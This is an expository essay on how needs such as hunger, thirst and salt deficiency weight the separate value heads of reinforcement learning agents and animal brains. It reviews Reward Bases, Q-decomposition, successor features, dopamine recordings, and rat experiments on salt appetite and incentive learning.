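To know an animal's weights, an observer would have to record its needs, find the function that turns them into weights, and check whether one need alters the weight on another. The last task could be by far the largest. Suppose the observer tests ten needs at five levels each. If the needs act independently, 50 measurements are enough, but if they might interact in any combination, there are 5¹⁰ states to test, or nearly ten million. Evidence that most needs hardly interact would therefore be very useful.

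Choices alone also can't determine a head's output and weight separately, because doubling the output and halving the weight gives the same total, and so the same choice. Smith and Read note a similar ambiguity in their model, where only the product of the loss-aversion factor and the need affects behaviour. Recording from the brain might help, but *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) lists how to observe the drive function as an open problem, since a neural signal that follows the state of the body could represent either that state or the drive computed from it.

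The weights are much easier to find in an artificial agent with explicit heads, because its designer wrote the function that sets them and can log every weight. But an agent can respond to its needs without having such weights. In *Neural Networks with Motivation*, Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2019) trained a network to move between four rooms that supplied water, food, sleep and work. The reward for entering a room was the agent's current need for what the room supplied, which is again a weighted sum. However, the network took the four needs and the agent's position as inputs and produced one value for each possible move, so nothing inside it had to correspond to a food prediction or a weight on food. An observer could still measure how hunger changed those values by varying the hunger input and holding everything else fixed, but would have to repeat the test for each position and each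 combination of the other needs.

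## When the weighted sum gives an action's true value

An observer who can read every critic head and every weight can compute the weighted sum for any action the agent considers. Whether that sum equals the reward the action will bring depends mostly on how the agent behaved while the heads learned. Under the right conditions, a short proof shows that the two are equal. Otherwise, the sum can be far from the true reward, though it may still predict what the agent does.

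### One error for each head

An agent with several heads calculates a separate prediction error for each. Suppose it moves from situation x to situation x′ and on the way receives an amount rᵢ of component i, such as food. The error for that head is

δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(x′) − Vᵢ(x)

and the agent adds αδᵢ to Vᵢ(x). The learning rate α is a small number, such as 0.1, that sets how far each error moves the estimate. Apart from the subscripts, this is the rule for an ordinary critic.

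Suppose an agent gets 1 unit of food and no water on a step, and γ is 1. The food head's value is 4 before the step and 5 after it, so its error is 1 + 5 − 4 = 2. The water head's value is 3 before and 2 after, so its error is 0 + 2 − 3 = −1. With both weights at 0.5, the weighted errors add up to 0.5. An ordinary critic whose value equaled the weighted sum would have a value of 3.5 both before and after the step. Its reward would be 0.5, so its error would also be 0.5. If the critic's value equals the weighted sum at the start, the two will remain equal after every update.

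The values they end up with also agree. Let π be the agent's policy, and let E stand for the average over everything that might happen while the agent follows π. With enough experience, head i settles on the discounted total of its own component,

Vᵢ(x) = E[rᵢ(0) + γrᵢ(1) + γ²rᵢ(2) + …]

where rᵢ(t) is the amount that arrives t steps from now. If the total reward at each step is the weighted sum Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ(t), the value of the policy is

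V(x) = E[Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ(0) + γ Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ(1) + γ² Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ(2) + …]

= Σᵢ wᵢ E[rᵢ(0) + γrᵢ(1) + γ²rᵢ(2) + …]

= Σᵢ wᵢVᵢ(x)

The weights can move outside the average because they are constants, and the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the components depend on one another. The proof therefore covers an agent that can have food or water but not both.

The proof requires the total reward to be a weighted sum, which it isn't if a large meal overshoots the body's set point. The weights must also stay constant for as long as the rewards keep arriving. Most importantly, E must be the same average in every head, so all the heads must describe the same future behaviour.

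The weighted sum is the value of the policy π, which may be poor. If the weights change once and then stay fixed, the new sum is the value of continuing the old behaviour under the new needs. An agent that changes its behaviour may achieve a higher value.

### Reward Bases

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) present the fullest brain model based on this identity in *Reward Bases*. They call the component rewards "reward bases", the heads "value bases" and the weights "motivational drives", which depend on needs such as hunger. The agent updates each head with that head's own error. It applies the weights only when it evaluates a situation, so a shift in need changes the total immediately.

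In the first demonstration by Millidge and colleagues, an agent wandered at random for 1,000 steps around a grid of 36 squares that held three different items, each with its own head. With all three weights at 1, the sum of the heads reproduced the values that an ordinary critic had learned from the total reward. When the weights were changed to 1, 0.5 and 0, the sum gave a new map of values without further learning.

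They describe this as instant generalisation of the optimal value function, but their proof supports a weaker claim. The agent had learned by wandering at random, so the new map gave the value of continuing to wander at random with the new needs. In an open room this is still a useful guide, because a random walker tends to reach nearby items sooner than distant ones. An agent that keeps stepping towards higher values will therefore probably reach the item it needs.

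In a harder test, only one of three objects was valuable at a time, and which one changed periodically. The agent adapted quickly but still needed some retraining after each switch. Millidge and colleagues think this was probably because limited exploration had left its value estimates approximate. The change of policy may also have contributed, because the heads had learned while the agent was heading for a different object.

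An agent that used the successor representation, which predicts future visits to every square, did about as well. It stored 36 × 36 = 1,296 numbers, compared with 36 × 3 = 108 for Reward Bases. But it could handle any new reward, while Reward Bases can only handle new mixtures of its existing components.

### A possible circuit

Millidge and colleagues place the computation in the basal ganglia. In the standard account, the cortex sends information about the current situation to the striatum, the main input area of the basal ganglia, and the striatum computes that situation's value. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain combine the reward with the change in value to get the prediction error. They send this error to the striatum, where it adjusts the connections from the cortex.

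The simplest way to add heads is to copy this circuit once for each component, with separate dopamine neurons for food errors and water errors. Fruit flies seem to have a similar arrangement. Different dopamine neurons in the fly's mushroom body, a learning centre, respond to sugar, water, courtship and unpleasant stimuli, and most of their connections stay within their own compartment.

In the other version, each dopamine neuron carries a mixture of errors and projects to the striatum through random connections. The heads still learned in simulations, because the connections from the striatum to the dopamine neurons gradually came to resemble the fixed random connections running the other way, so the errors adjusted the striatum in roughly the right direction. After training, the striatum's total output closely matched the value of each juice cue when only juice had a positive weight, and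 the value of each banana cue when only banana did.

The weights also have to reach the right neurons in the striatum. Millidge and colleagues suggest that dopamine neurons deliver the weights through slow background activity and the errors through short bursts. None of their data tests this hypothesis.

The model reproduces two well-known results. In the first, rats that are short of salt for the first time are immediately drawn to a lever that signals salt. In the model, a head has already learned how much salt follows the lever, and its weight switches from negative to positive when the rats need salt. In the second, rats that had eaten their fill of either food pellets or sucrose showed a lower dopamine response to the lever for that reward. This happened on the first trial, before they had received any of the reward while full.

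An ordinary critic reproduces neither result, because its values change only after new rewards arrive. But Millidge and colleagues chose the weights in the dopamine simulation to fit the data, and scaled the approach behaviour in the salt simulation to match the rats'. The simulations therefore show only that a weighted sum could produce these changes. Working out the consequences of actions from a model of the world could also produce them, and Millidge and colleagues don't deny that mammals do this.

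They also compare their model with Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic reinforcement learning. That theory allows one need to suppress another, but it has a single overall value, which has to change through new experience when the animal's needs change.

### Do dopamine neurons carry separate errors?

If the brain has heads that learn from separate errors, dopamine neurons should differ in how strongly they respond to different kinds of reward. Millidge and colleagues knew of only one published experiment that could test this with individual neurons. Lak and colleagues ran that experiment, and the relevant part involved 19 neurons from one monkey.

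The monkey saw five pictures, three predicting different volumes of juice and two predicting different amounts of banana. Its earlier choices between the pictures had shown how much it valued each reward, and it valued the largest juice and the largest banana rewards most. Across neurons, the correlation between responses to the pictures for these two rewards was close to zero and slightly negative. When the researchers shuffled the trials between the two pictures 1,000 times, the correlation was higher every time. Two neurons also clearly slowed their firing after the picture for the largest banana reward. If the neurons carried a single error signal, both pictures should have excited all of them, and the neurons that responded most to one picture should have responded most to the other.

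They then tested whether the effect of value on each neuron's firing depended on the type of reward. It depended significantly on type in 7 of the 19 neurons, at a 5% threshold with no correction for multiple tests. About one neuron would be expected to pass by chance, and none of 1,000 shuffled versions of the data produced as many as seven. Every neuron also fired more for more valuable rewards overall, and most seemed to respond to some mixture of the two types. These results fit the circuit with mixed errors better than the one with a separate set of dopamine neurons for each component.

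Millidge and colleagues tested whether neurons simply responded more to certain pictures by fitting a model with a separate response for each picture. This model described the data less well after they accounted for its extra parameters. Each neuron's preference was also similar in both halves of the recording session. However, the statistics can't show whether another monkey would have similar neurons, and with only two banana pictures, it is hard to separate the effect of the reward from that of the image. The monkey was also motivated to get both rewards throughout, so the recordings don't show how dopamine responses change with need. Millidge and colleagues call their result preliminary.

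Results from a more recent preprint suggest the opposite. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) trained mice to poke their noses into one port for food after one tone and into another port for water after a different tone. In hungry mice, 72% of 84 dopamine neurons responded to both tones, and in thirsty mice, 62% of 69 did. Neurons that responded strongly to one tone tended to respond strongly to the other, with a correlation of roughly 0.5 in both states.

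In hungry mice, the average peak of these responses was about three times as high for the food tone as for the water tone, while in thirsty mice it was higher for the water tone. When Mamaligas and colleagues activated the hunger-promoting AgRP neurons of fed mice, the response to the food tone grew larger than in real hunger, but the response to the water tone didn't change.

This is good evidence that hunger selectively raises the value of food cues, but weak evidence for separate errors, because a single overall error calculated from a weighted sum would behave the same way. The correlation doesn't rule out some specialisation either. If some neurons are more excitable than others, or look brighter under the microscope, their responses to food and water will be correlated even if each neuron also favours one of the two.

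The evidence for specialised neurons is stronger for responses that come after the animal swallows. In *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states* (2022), Grove, Gray and colleagues recorded a second wave of dopamine activity about ten minutes after thirsty mice started drinking, as the water entered their blood. When they put water or liquid food directly into the stomach, a neuron's response to one was unrelated to its response to the other. Mice also quickly learned to prefer a drink that rehydrated them, but not if the researchers silenced their dopamine neurons after they drank. These slow signals could train separate food and water heads on how food and water affect the body. But they may be closer to the rewards rᵢ than to the errors δᵢ, since Grove and colleagues describe them as tracking the state of the body.

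Dopamine neurons also respond to changes that don't affect a reward's value. Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex*, found that neurons in rats fired more when a reward had an extra drop and when it had a different flavour. *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* reports that when rats received grape or tropical punch Kool-Aid, which they liked equally, the neurons as a group carried information about what had changed. Dopamine can therefore convey more than a single error in value. But both drinks presumably meet the same needs, so a flavour signal is quite different from an error about food or water.

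### A junction with food or water

An agent has to choose between two actions. Action A leads to a junction where it can take 10 units of food or 10 units of water, but not both. Action B gives 6 units of each straight away. We ignore discounting for now.

If food and water both have a weight of 0.5, A is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, because the agent will get 10 units of either food or water. B is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 6, so B is better.

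Q-learning is a common method that updates a value as though the best available action will come next. If each head applies this rule separately, the food head uses the value of the food option at the junction, and the water head uses the value of the water option. The heads' values for A become (10, 10), and their weighted sum is 10. No single policy achieves both values, though each is correct for some policy.

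Heads that all learned under one policy can also become outdated. If the agent was always hungry and never thirsty while it learned, it took food at the junction, so the heads for A are (10, 0). These values are correct while the agent stays hungry. If it becomes thirsty instead, the weighted sum for A drops to 0, even though A followed by water would bring 10.

| How the heads learned | Weights now (food, water) | Heads for A | Total for A | Total for B | Best outcome after A |
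|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each with its own best choice | 0.5, 0.5 | 10, 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Together, while hungry | 1, 0 | 10, 0 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Together, while hungry | 0, 1 | 10, 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 |

In the last row, the sum for A equals the value to a thirsty agent of going to the junction and eating, as the identity implies. But this agent would no longer eat if it got there. The heads for the two options at the junction are (10, 0) and (0, 10), so a thirsty agent that compared them would drink.

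An observer who reads the sum will still correctly predict that an agent acting on it chooses B, even though B is the worse choice. The prediction fails if the agent plans past the junction, because the agent then compares the two options it would have there after taking A, finds one worth 10, and chooses A. To predict this, the observer would also have to read the heads at the junction and know how many steps ahead the agent plans.

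The inflated total in the top row also predicts that the agent will choose A, as long as the agent acts on the sum. But the total is 10 and the agent gets only 5, so the total doesn't predict how well the agent will do.

An inflated total can stop the agent from ever collecting a reward. Suppose the agent can wait at the junction, and γ is 0.9. Each head scores waiting at 9, the food head as though food will come next and the water head as though water will. With weights of 0.5, waiting totals 9 and either option totals 5. The agent waits, faces the same totals on the next step, and never eats or drinks. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls such a situation an attractor. In its example, which has the same structure, the agent stays put for ever if γ is greater than each reward's share of the two rewards combined. Here, each share is one half.

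### Training every head on the same choices

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed a way to avoid inflated totals. Each component of reward has its own subagent, which learns its own values. A central arbitrator adds up the subagents' values for each possible action and picks the action with the highest sum. Russell and Zimdars found that the whole agent reaches the best overall policy if the subagents learn by Sarsa, which updates each value using the action the agent actually takes next. The result is worse if they learn by Q-learning, where each subagent updates its values using whichever next action it rates highest.

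At the junction, the agent actually takes either food or water, so under Sarsa the head values for A are (10, 0) or (0, 10). If it chooses between them at random, the values settle around (5, 5). With weights of 0.5, the weighted sum is 5 in every case, and the agent correctly prefers B.

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues report a real example of the inflated total in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. They wanted to explain an agent's choices using separate values, so they compared ways of learning those values in a small grid world with cliffs, a monster, gold worth 10 and a treasure worth 15. Taking the treasure ended the episode. One agent, whose heads each learned from their own best action, reached the square next to the treasure and then walked into a wall until time ran out. Its gold head scored every move except taking the treasure as though the agent would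 still collect the gold. Its treasure head scored waiting almost as high as taking the treasure, since the treasure would still be there on the next step.

An explanation based on those heads would have been misleading, because the gold would never arrive. In the same world, the heads of the agents that learned from shared choices came to match the exact values almost perfectly.

Sarsa's smaller fault is that its values include the effects of the random actions agents usually take while they learn. If a hungry agent randomly takes water on 5% of its training visits to the junction, its heads for A become (9.5, 0.5). Once the random actions stop after training, A will bring 10 units of food, so the food head is slightly too low. Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this by updating every head as though the agent will next take the action with the highest total. They prove that with values in a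 lookup table, all the heads converge to the correct values for the best overall policy. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks, but their network version learned to land a simulated spacecraft safely, while the agent that updated each head using that head's own best next action got steadily worse.

These methods find the right values for one set of weights, so they don't help the agent that learned while hungry and has just become thirsty. It can correct its heads only by trying A again, which it has no reason to do while A totals 0. Suppose it occasionally tries A at random and drinks at the junction. With a learning rate of 0.1, the water head for A takes nine visits to rise above 6, which makes A's total higher than B's. Because the agent has only one set of heads, those same visits reduce the food head for A from 10 to about 3.9. If the agent then becomes hungry again, it will choose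 B, although A followed by food is still worth 10.

### Storing heads for several policies

Successor features, the discounted totals of reward components described by Barreto and colleagues, have the same limitation if the agent keeps them for just one policy. A thirsty agent using heads it learned while it was hungry still scores A at 0. To solve this, Barreto and colleagues store the heads for several policies and combine them through generalized policy improvement. For each action, the agent computes the weighted sum under every stored policy and keeps the highest as that action's score. It then takes the action with the highest score.

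Suppose the agent has stored two sets of heads for A: (10, 0) from a policy it learned while hungry and (0, 10) from one it learned while thirsty. When the agent is thirsty, A scores 0 under the first set and 10 under the second, so the agent uses the higher score and chooses A over B. With equal weights, A scores 5 under both sets and B scores 6, so the agent chooses B. Both decisions are right, and neither requires new learning.

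Barreto and colleagues prove that an agent following this rule does at least as well as it would by following any single stored policy. If each stored value can be wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ). In one of their tests, a simulated robot arm had to reach 12 targets but could train on only 4. It also improved on the other 8, although it had no policy trained for any of them.

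The guarantee doesn't mean the agent behaves as well as possible. If the junction also offered a melon with 8 units of food and 8 of water, a purely hungry agent would still take the 10 units of food, and a purely thirsty one would take the 10 units of water, so neither stored policy would choose the melon. With both weights at 0.5, A would score 5 under both policies and the agent would prefer B at 6, even though choosing A and taking the melon would be worth 8.

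A second theorem limits how much an agent can lose in this way. Ignoring errors in the values, the loss is at most

2/(1 − γ) × φ_max × d

where φ_max is the greatest size of the reward vector on any step and d is the distance between the present weights and the nearest weights for which the agent has stored a policy. The agent should therefore do well if its present needs resemble needs it has trained for. As a practical guide, though, the limit can be very loose. With the melon and a γ of 0.9, it comes to 160, while choosing B costs the agent only 1.2.

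Barreto and colleagues suggest storing a new policy only when the current weights are far enough from those already covered. This saves memory, but an agent with ten needs could still require a large number of policies because it has many combinations of needs to cover.

An observer would also need to know which policies the agent has stored. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy* (2022) explains that the agent's choice under generalized policy improvement depends on these policies as well as the weights. Someone who saw only the heads from the hungry policy would expect the thirsty agent to choose B. The score for an action is the maximum of several sums, and Barreto and colleagues point out that this maximum is generally not the value of any single policy. A fully informed observer can use the scores to predict which action the agent will take,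 but the agent may go on to collect more reward than the score predicts.

### Counting hunger twice

The identity requires that each head learn the amount of food or water, and that hunger and thirst enter only through the weights. Hunger counts twice if the agent multiplies food rewards by hunger before the food head learns from them, and multiplies the head's output by hunger again when choosing an action.

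At the original junction, with a food weight of 0.58 and a water weight of 0.42, A is worth 5.8, since the agent would take the food, and B is worth 6. If the heads learned from scaled rewards at these same levels of need, their values are (5.8, 0) for A and (3.48, 2.52) for B. Applying the weights again squares them, which exaggerates the stronger need. A then totals 3.36 and B totals 3.08, so the agent wrongly chooses A. If the two weights add up to 1, this mistake occurs whenever the food weight is between about 0.55 and 0.6.

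The error is worse if the agent's needs differ between learning and choice. If an agent learned with a water weight of 0, every water reward was multiplied by 0, so its heads for B are (6, 0). When it becomes thirsty, A and B both total 0, and its heads favor neither action.

An agent can scale the rewards by the weights if it leaves the weights out when it chooses an action. Millidge and colleagues discuss an earlier model that does this. Its totals are correct while needs are constant, but after needs change, the agent has to experience the rewards again to update its values.

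They also add what looks like double counting to their own model. In this version, need multiplies the whole prediction error, so hungry animals learn faster about food. They made this change in response to experimental findings. For example, fish that first encountered a stimulus while hungry later chose it more often than an equally palatable one they had first encountered when full.

Scaling the error changes how fast a head learns but not the value it converges to. Suppose a cue leads to 10 units of food and the need is 2. If the agent scales the reward, the head's estimate rises to 20. If it scales the error, the estimate rises faster than usual but stops at 10, because the error there is zero even when doubled.

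The head may not get that far if training is short. In the detailed version of the model, the effective learning rate is the base rate times the square of the need. After three meals with a base rate of 0.1, a head that started at 0 would reach 2.7 if the need was 1 and 0.7 if the need was 0.5. An animal that was hungrier during training would therefore value the cue more later than one that was less hungry, even if both were equally hungry by then. Its total would depend on its past hunger as well as its present hunger, as the fish experiment suggests it should.

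### Needs that change before the reward arrives

The weights in the sum reflect the agent's current needs, but the rewards may come much later. Suppose the junction is half a day's walk away. The agent is slightly hungry and fairly thirsty, with weights of 0.2 on food and 0.5 on water, and its heads for A are (10, 0). A totals 2 and B totals 4.2. If the food weight rises to 1 by the time the agent arrives, A's food will be worth 10. The heads predicted the food correctly, but the sum undervalued it by using the agent's hunger at the start of the walk instead of its hunger on arrival.

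The weighted sum can also overestimate an action's value, because eating reduces hunger. In a simulation by Shuvaev and colleagues, an agent moved between rooms for food, water, sleep and work. Each need reset to zero whenever the agent satisfied it, then grew by 1 per step. A food head for such an agent might count one unit for every step in the food room. With a γ of 0.9, the discounted total for staying there forever is 10 units. If the agent's need for food is 9 when it enters, the weighted sum is 90. But the need is 9 only on the first step. After that the rewards alternate between 0 and 1, so the true value is about 13.

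In that world, staying in one room brings an average reward of 0.5 per step, and moving back and forth between two rooms brings 1. If needs can grow large enough, the best of the strategies Shuvaev and colleagues compare is to tour all four rooms and spend three steps in each, which brings 10/3. This strategy works because needs build up while the agent is elsewhere, and a sum that uses only present weights leaves out this growth.

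Their network learned to tour the rooms when needs could grow large. It received the current needs as inputs, and its training rewards reflected how those needs changed, so its values accounted for future hunger. When the researchers withheld the needs from the network, only one of 41 trained agents learned to tour the rooms, although touring was the best strategy in about three quarters of the cases.

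Treating needs as part of the situation solves the timing problem but gives up many of the weighted sum's advantages. Millidge and colleagues object that the agent must learn from experience how each need affects value, and that it has many more situations to learn about, since each level of hunger now counts as a separate one. The approach may also fail when a need is new. An agent that has never been short of salt has no experience of salt as a reward, so it might have to taste salt while short of it before it valued the cue, whereas the rats approached the salt lever straight away.

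## Stored overall values when a need suddenly changes

Rats that are short of salt for the first time immediately approach a salt lever, which suggests that a change of need can alter a value without new learning. But rats often fail to adjust in this way. A rat that learned to press a lever for food while hungry may keep pressing just as much after it has eaten its fill, and a thirsty rat may show no preference for a lever that used to deliver a drink. An account of how needs affect value has to explain both kinds of behaviour.

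### The salt lever

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats using levers that slid out of the cage walls. One lever appeared with a sound, and soon afterwards a tube squirted salt water into the rat's mouth, whatever the rat did. The water was about three times as salty as the sea, and it made the rats gape in disgust. Another lever signalled sugar water in the same way, and a control lever signalled nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

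One night the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the hormonal signals of salt deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day the salt lever came out without any salt water. The first time it appeared, the rats went up to it, and within a few seconds they were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. The drugs had all night to work, so the change was "instant" only in the sense that it showed at the first encounter.

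The rats approached the sugar lever about as much as before and still ignored the control lever, so they were not just more excitable. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that training with the sugar lever may have helped the rats treat a metal lever as attractive. That might explain why they gnawed the salt lever, but not why they chose it over the control lever.

Later the same day, the salt water followed the lever again. The rats now licked their lips and paws as they normally do for sweet tastes, but they were no more attracted to the lever than before they tasted the salt. They seem to have had nothing left to learn about the lever, unless their interest was already at its maximum. After several days with free access to salt, they were much less attracted to the lever, although they had not tasted the very salty water again.

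The effect also occurs without levers. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which rats short of salt sought out a sour or bitter drink that experimenters had once mixed with salt. The drink no longer contained salt, and the rats hadn't tasted any since becoming short of it.

### Hungry in training, thirsty in the test

The contrasting result comes from experiments in which rats had to act to get their reward. *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) summarises the original work by Dickinson and Dawson. Hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one of which produced sugar water and the other food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty and let them use the lever and chain again, but neither produced anything. This is called an extinction test, and it prevents the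 rats from learning the reward's new worth during the test.

Thirsty rats favoured the action that had produced sugar water over the one that had produced dry pellets, but only if they had previously consumed both rewards while thirsty. The other rats worked equally hard at both actions, even though sugar water relieves thirst and dry pellets don't.

Dickinson and Dawson called the missing step incentive learning. An animal learns how good something is in a particular bodily state by consuming it in that state. It can learn this without the lever. As Byrnes recounts in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, some rats had received pellets and sugar water at various times before they saw the lever or chain. This helped if they had been thirsty when they received them, but not if they had been hungry, so familiarity with the drink was not enough.

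Lopez and colleagues found the same pattern when thirst was reduced. They let 32 rats drink a flavoured solution, half while thirsty and half while not. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for that solution. Before an extinction test, half of each group had free access to water and the rest stayed thirsty.

| State when first drinking the solution | State in the test | Presses in the test, as a share of the last training session |
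|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |

In the extinction test, the top group pressed reliably less than the other three, which did not differ reliably from one another. The rats in the second row were no longer thirsty, but they pressed as though they were. When pressing earned the drink again, the rats that had had free water pressed at 71% and 77% of their training level, compared with 96% and 85% for the thirsty ones. The drink was therefore worth less to the rats that had had free water, but in the extinction test only those that had previously drunk it while not thirsty pressed less.

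The individual percentages are imprecise because each group had only eight rats, but a further experiment with 36 rats supports the explanation. Each rat drank one solution while thirsty and another while not, then learned to earn one with the lever and the other with the chain. In an extinction test without thirst, the rats cut back on the action that had earned the solution they had previously drunk when not thirsty. They had received both solutions in the same cage, so associations with the cage can't explain why they reduced one action more than the other.

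The pattern also holds for hunger. Lopez and colleagues describe Balleine's rats, which learned to press for pellets while hungry. After free access to food, those that had never eaten the pellets on a full stomach pressed as much as rats that were still hungry. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* also reports that rats that learned to press when well fed did not immediately press more when they became hungry. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* repeats the finding for reduced hunger, though the size of the effect depended on how long the rats had trained.

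### Accepting or overriding the overall guess

Byrnes explains both results using his model of the brain, in which the Steering Subsystem receives visceral predictions, such as a forecast of tasting salt, and one overall guess at a thought's value. The Steering Subsystem can use that guess as the thought's actual value, or its innate circuits can override the guess by responding to the visceral predictions in light of the body's needs.

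During training, the salt lever came to trigger a forecast of salt, and because the salt was disgusting, the overall guess for the lever became negative. On the day of the test, the forecast was the same and the guess was presumably still negative. But an innate circuit makes a forecast of salt attractive when the body lacks salt, so the Steering Subsystem issued a positive value and the rats approached the lever. In the weighted sum, the weight on the salt forecast had changed from negative to positive.

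If a thirsty rat has never drunk sugar water while thirsty, the thought of pressing the lever doesn't trigger a strong enough forecast of drinking for the thirst circuit to respond. The Steering Subsystem then uses the overall guess, which the rat learned while hungry and which is about as high for the pellets as for the drink, so the rat has no reason to prefer the lever. Byrnes points out that the rat's brain contains all the necessary information. Innate wiring makes drinking good during thirst, and the learned system has recorded that the lever leads to a drink, but no signal connects the two.

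Experience can fill this gap by changing the predictor's guess. If the rat drinks sugar water while thirsty, the Steering Subsystem issues a positive value, and the predictor learns to guess high when the rat feels thirsty and thinks of sugar water. Later the rat learns that pressing the lever produces sugar water. In the test it feels thirsty and thinks of pressing the lever to get sugar water, so the guess is high, the Steering Subsystem accepts it, and the rat presses the lever.

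A change of need can therefore reweight visceral predictions, which requires no new experience of the reward, or change the output of the learned guess, which does require it. The second change doesn't fit the simple formula in which bodily state affects only the weights. Thirst is an input to the overall guess, so once the rat has learned what thirst implies, the guess can change as soon as the rat becomes thirsty. An observer who read the guess while the rat was hungry would then have to read it again.

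Reweighting and learning may both have contributed to the last stage of the salt experiment. Robinson and Berridge say that the lever's value only partly returned to negative once the rats had enough salt. Reweighting would explain the fall. The fall may have been incomplete because the rats had enjoyed salt water after the lever on the day they were short of salt, which could have raised the lever's stored overall value.

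### How far ahead a visceral prediction reaches

This explanation has to account for why the salt lever triggered a useful forecast and the lever for sugar water did not. Byrnes suggests that visceral predictions fade rapidly if time, distraction or further steps separate a thought from the outcome, whereas the overall guess fades much less. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds with its sound playing, and the salt water arrived as the lever retracted. Eight seconds is fairly long, but the rat's situation hardly changed, so its thoughts when the lever appeared would have resembled its thoughts just before the salt arrived. By contrast, a rat that pressed the lever for sugar water still had to walk to the drink and push open a flap.

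Flap openings offer a test of this idea. In the 1992 experiments with food, Balleine recorded how often rats opened the flap in front of the food as well as how often they pressed the lever. Byrnes reports that rats trained hungry and tested full, which had never had the food when full, pressed the lever frequently but did not go in to get the food. Rats trained full and tested hungry did the opposite, pressing slowly but opening the flap often. The change in hunger therefore immediately affected opening the flap, the last action before eating, but not the earlier lever pressing.

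Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the overall guess, which the rat learned while hungry, is 10 at the point of eating and 5% lower at each earlier step, while the forecast of eating starts at 1 and halves with each earlier step. When the rat is full, an innate circuit subtracts 20 times the forecast from the guess. Subtracting is a simplification, since Byrnes gives no formula for combining the two.

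| Steps before eating | Overall guess | Forecast of eating | Total when full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | −10 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 7.7 | 0.03 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 0.001 | 6.0 |

The full rat is attracted to food five or ten steps away and sets out for it, but one step from the food the total is negative, so the rat stops. It may then see the lever again and start over.

The original result could be due to scent, since the flap might have smelled of food and the Steering Subsystem has its own access to smells. Byrnes says that a more systematic study by Balleine and colleagues in 1995 again found that incentive learning mattered only slightly for actions just before the reward and more for earlier ones. Another possible explanation is that going to the food is a Pavlovian response (a reaction to a cue for food), whereas pressing a lever is instrumental (done to bring about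 a result). *The positive valence system* says that changes of need affect Pavlovian responses directly and instrumental ones only after experience. But opening the flap also brings the rat its food, so it seems to be instrumental too. Distance from the reward seems to explain the difference better, though the evidence doesn't rule out the Pavlovian explanation.

Byrnes also retells a story about Dickinson's holiday in Sicily. Dickinson ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine, and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to the stalls to see the fruit, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. An observer who read his nausea forecast at the hotel would have seen no sign that he wouldn't enjoy the watermelon. Gagging taught him that watermelon was unpleasant, and from then on the overall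 guess could put him off before he left the hotel.

It is less clear why visceral predictions reach only a short way ahead. Byrnes notes that the overall guess occupies perhaps 20% of the extended striatum in rodents, while each visceral prediction has a tiny fraction of a percent. A predictor that small may be unable to recognise a complicated plan that leads to food. A commenter on his post listed other possibilities, including that a predictor links an outcome only to thoughts from the last half second, or that it learns slowly about earlier steps. If slow learning is the cause, more training should extend the reach, but it wouldn't help a predictor that can't represent the plan. The commenter also suggested that predictors might take into account how soon a plan's outcome is due, so that someone would salivate less at the thought of buying salty crackers in an hour than in two minutes.

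Byrnes expects the fading to be a matter of degree and perhaps weaker in monkeys and humans than in rats. Applying the limit of a few seconds or steps to people would require further evidence.

### A need for salt that drives the wrong action

An experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas (1983) looks at first like a counterexample. Rats that were suddenly short of salt pressed a lever more, without having tasted salt in that state, even though they'd had to walk to the salt water after pressing. If they pressed more because of a forecast of salt, that forecast evidently covered the few steps between pressing and drinking.

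In Byrnes's simplified description, the training cage had salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats, pressing the lever opened the salt-water door, and the plain-water door occasionally opened by itself. The arrangement was reversed for the others. Both doors opened equally often. During the test, the rats were short of salt, the doors stayed shut and the lever did nothing.

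The two groups pressed the lever equally often, though the lever had given one group salt water and the other only plain water. Both pressed more because they were short of salt, and even more if they had tasted the salt water many times in training. A prediction tied to pressing the lever would have affected the first group much more than the second.

Byrnes thinks the cage triggered the forecast, because the rats had been in it whenever they tasted salt. Since they lacked salt, the Steering Subsystem responded with a positive value, which applied to whatever the rat was thinking of doing. Pressing the lever was a prominent option, so the rats often pressed it. This explanation is consistent with the claim about short reach and also accounts for the effect of how often the rats had tasted the salt. However, Byrnes devised it to fit a known result, and he would need an independent measure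 of the forecast to confirm the explanation.

If he is right, reading the salt head and its weight could mislead an observer. In the rats whose lever had only ever given plain water, the reading would be high just before they pressed. An observer might conclude that the rats expected the lever to produce salt, when the salt forecast came from their surroundings. The reading would show that salt made the thought attractive, but not that the action led to salt.

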